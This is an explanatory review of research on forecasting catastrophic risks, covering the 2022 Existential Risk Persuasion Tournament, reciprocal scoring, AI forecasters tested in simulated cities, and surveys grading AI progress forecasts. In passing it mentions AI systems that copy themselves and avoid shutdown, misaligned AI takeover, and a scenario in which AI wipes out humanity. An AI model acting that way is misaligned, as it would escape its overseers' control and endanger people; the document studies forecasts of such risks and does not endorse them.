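Accuracy on short-run questions may be weakly linked to accuracy on catastrophic risks, because short-run questions rarely test small probabilities. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. The study found that forecasts generally matched observed frequencies but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

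Even if forecasting skill transferred perfectly, it would help only if the better forecasters agreed with each other about the catastrophe. They didn't in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that people's accuracy on resolved questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-term risk.

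### Predicting other forecasters

Another substitute for the missing outcome is other people's judgment. In 2021 the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, proposed reciprocal scoring. Two groups of forecasters answer the same question without communicating, and researchers reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and well informed does best by working out the right answer, because the other group will be trying to do the same. In the team's tests on questions that did resolve, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

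The method depends on who is in the groups. *Good Judgment Project*, a commentary on this kind of scoring, points out that good forecasters who know that many of the others are weak will correctly predict a poor answer, and everyone will converge on it. This rules out open tournaments. Selecting forecasters carefully doesn't remove a bias that the groups share. If two groups were drawn from a field that only people with high estimates chose to join, each would correctly predict the other's estimate of 12%, and both would get excellent scores whether the true figure was 12% or 2%.

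Having a panel judge the outcome can also make it unclear what a forecast means. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked members to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* objects that the answers are not probabilities, since someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure of it.

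### Earlier steps and warning signs

A catastrophe usually requires several earlier events, and forecasts of some of them can be checked early. *Forecasting and Prediction* describes estimating the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. The forecaster Eli Lifland used this technique to estimate a chance of about 35% that misaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100. According to *Forecasting and Prediction*, the technique is believed to improve forecasts because the errors in the separate estimates cancel out.

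When a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps in a chain, the errors cancel only in part. Suppose a chain has six steps, and the estimate of each is typically wrong by 20% in one direction or the other. If the errors are independent, the answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.6. If the forecaster is a worrier who puts every step 20% too high, the answer will be about three times the correct figure. Multiplying therefore beats a direct guess only if people judge the separate steps much better than they judge the whole. A single chain can also make the risk look too small, because it leaves out every other route to disaster.

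Scoring the early steps is useful, but the disagreement may be about the last one. The two forecasters who both gave a pathogen a 10% chance of escaping from a laboratory would get identical scores on that question, even though their probabilities for the pandemic differ by a factor of four.

Researchers try to locate the disagreement by asking conditional questions about warning signs: what people would think in 2030 if some event had happened by then, and what they would think if it hadn't. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people. The concerned participants put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the arguments, and their views changed very little.

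The institute then looked for a question that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two groups' estimates closer together. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The question that would change the concerned group's estimate most was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their own estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they gave it only about a 1% chance.

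Researchers can check those numbers in one way without waiting for 2030. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If the sceptics see a 1% chance that their estimate will rise to 1%, they should expect it to fall to about 0.09% otherwise. Numbers that pass this check can still be badly wrong, and by 2030 everyone will only have moved to another estimate that nobody can score.

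A warning sign may also shift people's estimates without causing any danger. The concerned group said that a long war between major powers would change their estimate a great deal. Such a war might speed up investment in dangerous AI, or it might only reveal that the world was less stable than people had thought, and a conditional forecast does not distinguish between the two.

Warning signs can also change people's forecasts a lot without bringing them into agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of the LEAP panel from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress was slow until 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. By 2030 these experts should know roughly which forecast applies, but not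 whether it is accurate.

### Asking for very small numbers

How researchers ask the question may matter more than any of this. The XPT's organizers asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, they first gave people examples of small probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

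The gap between a worrier's 10% and a calm colleague's 1% is tiny by comparison. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which of them lowered the answers. Specialists with settled views may be less easily swayed by such changes. The LEAP experts answered in percentages and still gave an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 only a 0.08% chance if progress was slow. But nobody seems to have published the same comparison for experts, and Karger says in the interview that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

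To find out which response format works best, researchers need events whose true chances they know. *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* (Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch, 2013) compared five formats this way. A newer approach is to simulate whole worlds many times. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. It ran 15 cities, paused each at two points and replayed the next ten game years 1,000 times from each pause. If a disaster happened in 12 of the 1,000 replays, its true chance was about 1.2%.

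Twenty-four AI models read a report on each city and answered thousands of forecasting questions. On the 940 questions about events that happened in up to 5% of replays, the true chance averaged 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated the risk by less. In the strategy game FreeCiv, the average forecasts for rare events ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true chance averaged 2%.

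Some of this excess comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose half the cities have a 1% chance of a disaster and half have a 9% chance, and the report doesn't reveal which is which. The best forecast is 5% for every city. If the researchers look only at the cities with the low chance, that forecast seems five times too high. But missing information doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. With the same handicap, a simple forecast based on other cities' records beat 8 of the 24 models in Micropolis, and its equivalent in FreeCiv beat 15.

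The same models made the opposite mistake about quantities, which they tended to underestimate. When Lee and colleagues asked how large something would be 150 turns later in FreeCiv, the outcome exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have done so at most 25% of the time. For historical American measles outbreaks, the outcome exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time at 20 weeks. As with the specialists in the Congo Ebola study, whether a forecaster seems alarmist can depend on whether they are forecasting an event's probability or its size.

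With 1,000 replays, the smallest chance that Lee and colleagues could detect was 0.1%, far above the one-in-a-million figures that some people give for extinction. But a replay of ten game years takes about a tenth of a second, so a single processor core could run a million of them in about 31 hours. People could take the same test, and some could fill in a worry questionnaire first. The results would still concern a simulated city whose rules somebody wrote, and real disasters may arise in ways that no simulation includes.

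### What AI forecasters add

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In August 2026, they held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected to another comparison because the human scores in it dated from July 2024 (*The Copier Line*). That objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines competed at the same time.

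For catastrophes, the main advantage of these systems is that they can forecast many risks repeatedly at little cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median of four leading AI models' forecasts for many disasters over many periods. In September 2026 it put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The LEAP experts had said about 2% by 2050 on a similar question. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they disagreed about as much as many specialists do.

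A good record on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to forecasting unprecedented catastrophes, for bots as well as people. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews 11 analyses and reports that, among the winning bots of a late 2025 contest, the practice most closely linked to doing better was capping forecasts at a maximum and a minimum. A cap protects a bot from a severe penalty when it is confidently wrong. But a bot with a minimum of 1%, for example, will give the same forecast for a one-in-a-hundred danger and a one-in-a-million one.

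Conditional questions are also harder for these systems. Alexander writes that they did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that researchers there still thought they were behind top superforecasters. In the FreeCiv experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models a true fact about the game's future and asked them to revise their forecasts. When the fact should have changed the answer by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but so often by too much or too little that their forecasts were no better on average. They did better with cause and effect in a simulated epidemic, where all 23 models that the team scored beat a forecast that ignored the effect of a vaccination campaign.

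The errors in the simulated worlds could make the dashboard's 6% too high, if its models overstate rare events, or too low, if they underestimate how far things can grow. The dashboard uses the most capable models, which overshot less in the simulations, but Lee and colleagues ran their models at the lowest reasoning settings available, so either error may be a different size in the dashboard.

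## What did the 2022 tournament find about worried and unworried forecasters?

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. It asked specialists in catastrophe and proven generalist forecasters the same questions, had them argue, and recorded their answers for scoring. The organizers grouped people by expertise and forecasting record, not by how much they worried. But the two groups gave very different odds of disaster, so the results are the best available evidence on whether people who expect catastrophe forecast differently in other ways.

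### Who took part

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses these numbers in a summary written with the institute, but also reports there that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there can't have been only 80. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general.

The institute recruited experts partly through organizations that work on existential risk, and about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts were therefore not a representative sample of their professions, and the self-selection that raises a field's average estimate probably affected this group too.

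Participants first forecast alone. They then joined online teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. In the third stage the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and in the last stage each team looked at another team's forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

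The organizers paid for accuracy and for persuasion. They could score forecasts for dates up to 2030 against what happened. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. They also gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, which gave participants a reason to share information that others lacked.

### How far apart the groups were

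The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. The table gives each group's median forecast for the period up to 2100. The experts in each row specialized in that row's subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
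| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

All these forecasts date from before the release of ChatGPT, since participants stopped updating at the end of October 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratios between their estimates of extinction risk were almost the same. AI experts gave extinction from AI 7.9 times the probability that superforecasters did, and nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear war 7.4 times. The two sets of experts were different people with different evidence, so disagreement about AI in particular can't account for both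 gaps.

Forecasters who gave a threat a low probability could also still be concerned about it. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided an imaginary $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when, after the tournament, they had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of the threats. People who put extinction from AI at well under 1% still wanted more work on it than on anything else, as someone applying the rule about the flood barriers would.

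### Why high estimates go together

The finding most relevant to temperament is that forecasters' estimates of different risks were highly correlated. Those who gave a higher chance of disaster from AI also tended to give higher chances of disaster from biological threats and nuclear weapons. We would expect this if some people are disposed to see danger, but there are several other explanations.

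The least interesting explanation is that the correlation comes from mixing two groups. Suppose experts give about seven times the superforecasters' figure for every threat, and that within each group a person's view of AI is unrelated to their view of nuclear war. Pooling everyone would still produce a strong correlation, because anyone who gave a high estimate on one question would probably be an expert and so give high estimates on the others. The institute's announcement gives neither the correlation's size nor separate results for the two groups, so we can't tell how much of it would remain within each group.

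People also have different habits with small numbers. Three forecasters might all think a disaster is possible but very unlikely, and write 1%, 0.1% and one in a million. If each does the same for AI, pathogens and nuclear war, their answers will be perfectly correlated across subjects although they hold the same opinion. Participants do seem to have handled such numbers very differently. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that 7 of 163 people gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear extinction, though few people could defend a literal zero. A member of the institute's staff, replying to a reader of the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, reported that one superforecaster had begun by putting AI extinction by 2030 at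 21.9%. The superforecasters' final median for that question was one in a million.

A habit of writing large or small numbers can't fully explain the forecasts, because superforecasters gave different risks for different threats. Their median extinction risk from AI was about five times their median for nuclear war and 38 times their median for engineered pathogens. But these ratios compare group medians, and such a habit would raise or lower all of one person's answers together without changing the ratios between them.

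Forecasters' views of how fragile civilization is would also link their estimates for different risks, and rationally so. Someone who thinks supply chains would collapse for good after a billion deaths should give higher odds of extinction from every cause, because the survivors would need food whatever caused the deaths. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate gives a rough idea of how fragile that group thought humanity was. For all causes together, the experts' estimates imply that about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the superforecasters' imply 11%. For AI alone, the shares are closer, at 25% and 18%. Different views of fragility could therefore explain a good part of the overall gap in extinction estimates but little of the gap over AI, where the groups mostly disagreed about whether a catastrophe would happen at all.

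If a general disposition to see danger works the way trait anxiety seems to, it should raise estimates of near and ordinary dangers too. But the two groups agreed about one such danger, with both expecting about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Similarly, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most convinced of the risk from AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

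Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a wrong answer is unlikely to embarrass them. That would apply to sceptics as well as worriers. People worried about AI offer a simpler explanation. They reply that their argument concerns systems far more capable than those of 2022 and never implied that anything terrible would happen by 2024. Both explanations fit the data.

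A commenter on the institute's announcement defended the temperament explanation, guessing that neuroticism works as a background belief that the world is dangerous. That would explain why people could agree about the next few years and still disagree about the century. The experiment with screams and unfamiliar shapes offers some support, since anxious people judged the familiar shape as others did and expected more trouble only from the new ones. But the effect was tiny, much too small to explain a sevenfold gap between groups.

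The commenter proposed giving all the participants a test of the five broad personality traits. The commenter also suggested comparing the experts and superforecasters on openness, because an expert willing to spend months debating catastrophic risks with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, whereas the superforecasters already had forecasting as a hobby. The dropout rates are consistent with this, since 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

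### Better guessers gave lower odds

Participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts, a skill called intersubjective accuracy, gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this had a median of 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, which put them below the median for all superforecasters.

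There are several reasons to be cautious about counting this result against the people with high estimates. Nobody yet knows whether people who do well at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future. The best fifth of AI experts was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small circle who have discussed forecasts with each other a lot, which would make them good at guessing one another's answers whether or not those answers were right.

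Karger and colleagues found that people strongly convinced of the risk from AI overestimated how high other people's estimates would be. Someone who assumes that others roughly share their opinion will predict those estimates well if the opinion is common and badly if it is rare. More than half the tournament's participants were superforecasters with low estimates, so a person with a high estimate who made this ordinary mistake would do worse than a person with a low estimate who made the same one. The pattern is some evidence that people with high estimates understood other informed people's views less well, which is a fault in a forecaster, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk itself.

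Not all good forecasters give low odds. A reader of the institute's summary pointed to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. Thirteen of its members had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, but the difference in definition seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

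### The first 38 answers

By the middle of 2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The institute scored the forecasts on these questions and found that superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

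Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat simple algorithms that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such algorithms are hard to beat on those questions. The no-change algorithm would also correctly predict no catastrophe every year until one happened.

Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, a gain more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Still, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend.

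The groups had similar overall scores, but the errors ran in opposite directions in two fields. On AI, every group underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so the most. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome for three standard tests of language models and for an AI system's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
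|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. This evidence favours the experts' forecasts by odds closer to 2 or 4 to 1 than to the 65 to 1 or so that comes from multiplying the four ratios together. Multiplying them would be right only if the questions were independent, but all four results had the same cause, which was that language models improved much faster than most people expected.

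The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

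These two errors bear on the question of temperament because a gloomy person should have been slow to expect good news such as cheap clean hydrogen. The experts, who gave the higher odds of extinction, were also more hopeful about green technology. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so this doesn't show that any one person was both gloomy about AI and hopeful about hydrogen. But the groups' results fit the idea that experts expect more change in their own field better than the idea that experts expect the worst. People who follow a technology closely may be inclined to think it will soon matter a great deal, whether the effects are good or bad.

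The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the various risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate, so these results don't show whose long-run estimates to trust.

The null result doesn't rule out a weak link between accuracy and risk estimates. If accurate forecasters really did give slightly lower risks, with a correlation of 0.1, a study of 169 people would have only about a one in four chance of detecting it. Scores from 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, which makes any true relationship look weaker. The data are still good evidence against a strong link in either direction. They don't support the claim that good forecasters dismiss extinction risk, or the claim that we should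 trust the end-of-century forecasts of people who foresaw AI progress.

More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Eight weeks of argument

Four months of discussion in the tournament changed few minds. Participants who commented on the results partly blamed the format. One recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive. By then, the participant had forgotten the reasoning behind the original forecast. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

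The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the eight-week project, which ran in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had each said in the XPT that AI had less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject, and the organizers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. A catastrophe counted as existential only if humanity went extinct or spent at least a million years with either fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion of yearly output.

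The sceptics read a series of essays arguing for taking AI risk seriously and questioned specialists in three group sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End | Range at the end |
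|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (median) | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned (median) | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited something like an argument from the other side, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arose. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

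Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the groups had simply misunderstood each other, since each side could summarize the other's case well. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned view left out the first point in the concerned group's own summary, which was that survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely.

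This omission may be important, because the estimated risk depends heavily on whether someone assumes that a chain of events is needed to avoid disaster or to cause it. If avoiding disaster takes five successes, each with an 80% chance, the risk of disaster is about 67%. If disaster takes five failures, each with a 20% chance, the risk is about 0.03%. The individual probabilities are the same in both cases, so estimating them more carefully will not show which structure is right. The concerned participants relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

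Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (a median of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group). Their forecasts were also close when the organizers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, covering extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

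The sceptics put the chance of AI doing humanity terrible harm within a thousand years at 30%, so they were probably not just calm people. Several also objected to being called unconcerned, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Forecasters face no consequences for being wrong about the year 3000, so perhaps nobody should give these numbers too much weight. But they do suggest that the groups differed more in how quickly they expected change than in how gloomy they were in general.

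The two groups also disagreed about human resilience. When the organizers asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Comparing these with their final estimates of existential catastrophe, 20% and 0.12%, suggests that the concerned group thought most such disasters would cause extinction or permanently ruin humanity, and that the sceptics thought few would. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about a third of the gap between the final estimates. The rest comes from disagreement about whether AI would kill that many people.

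Participants and organizers proposed about 250 cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. They made quick forecasts on 33 of these and careful ones on four. Even the best crux, about AI systems that can copy themselves and avoid being shut down, was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. The concerned group would learn most from questions about alignment research, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, so evidence that persuaded one group would often not persuade the other. Near-term economic effects, a common topic in public debate, would hardly change either group's views.

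One highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such a change as a sign that new evidence has appeared, but they could also be following their friends.

Critics of the study noted that the organizers had picked the sceptics for being sceptical, so the sceptics' failure to change their minds is weaker evidence against the case for AI risk than it would be from superforecasters chosen at random. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics replied that people who start with low estimates can still raise them by a few points when they see flaws in their reasoning, and that this hadn't happened. Both points are right, and both also apply to the concerned group, whose members were recommended as able advocates for their view.

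Together, the tournament and the project make it hard to attribute the disagreement to ignorance of the other side's arguments or to different forecasts for the next few years. Temperament remains a possible explanation, but mostly because nobody has tested it. No published result from either study appears to include a measure of anxiety, worry or neuroticism. In its account of the project, the institute leaves personality to future research and offers only impressions. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered more emails, so they may have been more conscientious. Some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to experience, but nobody in the account suggested that it was more anxious.

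A worry questionnaire would not have settled much in the smaller study, because with eleven people on each side, the groups would have had to differ by about 1.25 standard deviations for the organizers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The full tournament could have detected a correlation as small as about 0.22 between worry and estimated risk if everyone had stayed to the end.

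## Did people worried about AI forecast its progress better?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts gave higher odds of extinction from AI than the superforecasters did, and they also forecast the speed of AI progress more accurately. If people who worry about AI generally forecast its progress better, their estimates of disaster might deserve extra weight. But while researchers can often check forecasts of AI's capabilities within a year, nearly all forecasts of how much harm will follow are still unresolved.

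The newer surveys did not measure temperament, so worried forecasters can be identified only by the high probabilities they give to very bad outcomes from AI.

### A survey of mostly worried forecasters

From the end of November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded, having heard of the survey through social media, a mailing list or the organizers' networks. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than people.

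Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers gave at least 10%. About 73% of the AI Digest respondents said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

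| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a strong human result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
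| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was very close on two of the five benchmarks, somewhat high on SWE-bench and too low on the other two. The FrontierMath result was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the model's reported score of 24% was already higher than the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement forecast somewhat too high, and the two errors largely cancelled in the combined figure.

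Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. Across all seven questions, about 77% of the ranges did. This is good calibration, and far better than the British experts managed in April 2020, when their 75% ranges for COVID-19 contained the answer only 36% of the time. Respondents did worst on revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the answer. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the true starting point.

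Respondents also forecast OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that the rating for autonomous action would, and both rose. The median chance that the rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise to "high" was 30%. Epoch AI counts that as having happened too, because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the old standard. That judgment is debatable, since OpenAI had replaced its rating system in April 2025 and Binksmith and colleagues had planned to leave the question unresolved. If we accept it, the three median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% each time.

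Even this worried group underestimated how soon AI could help an amateur make a weapon. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats, which seems to have been right, but they missed that models could help non-experts with known ones.

People worried about AI erred the other way about public alarm, which they overestimated. The few who expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the top problem thought job losses and safety fears would push the number up. In the 2022 tournament, people strongly convinced of the risk from AI also overestimated other people's estimates, which may be the same mistake.

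### Were the more worried respondents more accurate?

The published analysis doesn't directly show whether people worried about AI forecast its progress better. The organizers asked everyone about the risk of an extremely bad outcome, and Binksmith and colleagues said the answers would help show whether forecasters who saw a high risk or a low risk did best. They charted each group's predictions, but when the results came in, Epoch AI compared accuracy only between people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later.

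The people with early dates and the people with late ones forecast the benchmarks about equally well. On a scale where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, the group with late dates averaged 0.059 and the group with early dates −0.014. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Calculating from that p-value, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.09 in favour of the early group to 0.24 in favour of the late group, which is small either way.

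The date by which someone expects human-level AI is a poor measure of how worried they are, since a person can expect it in 2029 and look forward to it. People who expect it later also don't necessarily forecast lower benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He disagrees with forecasters who expect it sooner largely about how much can be inferred from benchmark scores.

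Comparing the risk groups would take little extra work, but the survey included few people who weren't worried. If all 421 had answered the risk question, about 105 would be in the lower group, and the organizers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. They could easily miss a smaller gap. Even the lower group would include people who gave a 10% chance of something like extinction, and most forecasters would consider those people worried.

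AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists three of the nonprofit's staff in 10th, 16th and 41st place among 413 ranked forecasters. The group is very worried about AI, and published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipes out humanity. Three places in the top tenth is a good result, but the list includes only staff who agreed to attach their names to their forecasts. They also forecast AI for a living, so their success could be due to knowledge rather than worry.

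Compared with other respondents, people worried about AI did best on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which rose more slowly than forecast. Someone who expected more of everything would have done badly on public concern. The worried respondents did worst on SWE-bench and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

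*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and gave dates and numbers that people could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's writers, compared it with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantity, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65%, which rose to about 75% by July 2026 with more data.

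The result depends on how they average. Combining whole categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. They preferred the first method, although it was less flattering. That choice and their decision to publish a spreadsheet of every prediction offer some reassurance about people marking their own work.

The errors went in both directions. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion in October, four months late. The length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured in hours of human work, grew at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the writers' model and 66% of the pace in their original graph,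 which contained a mistake.

If progress is slower than the scenario assumed, its dates move later. The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen from August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the 65% dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

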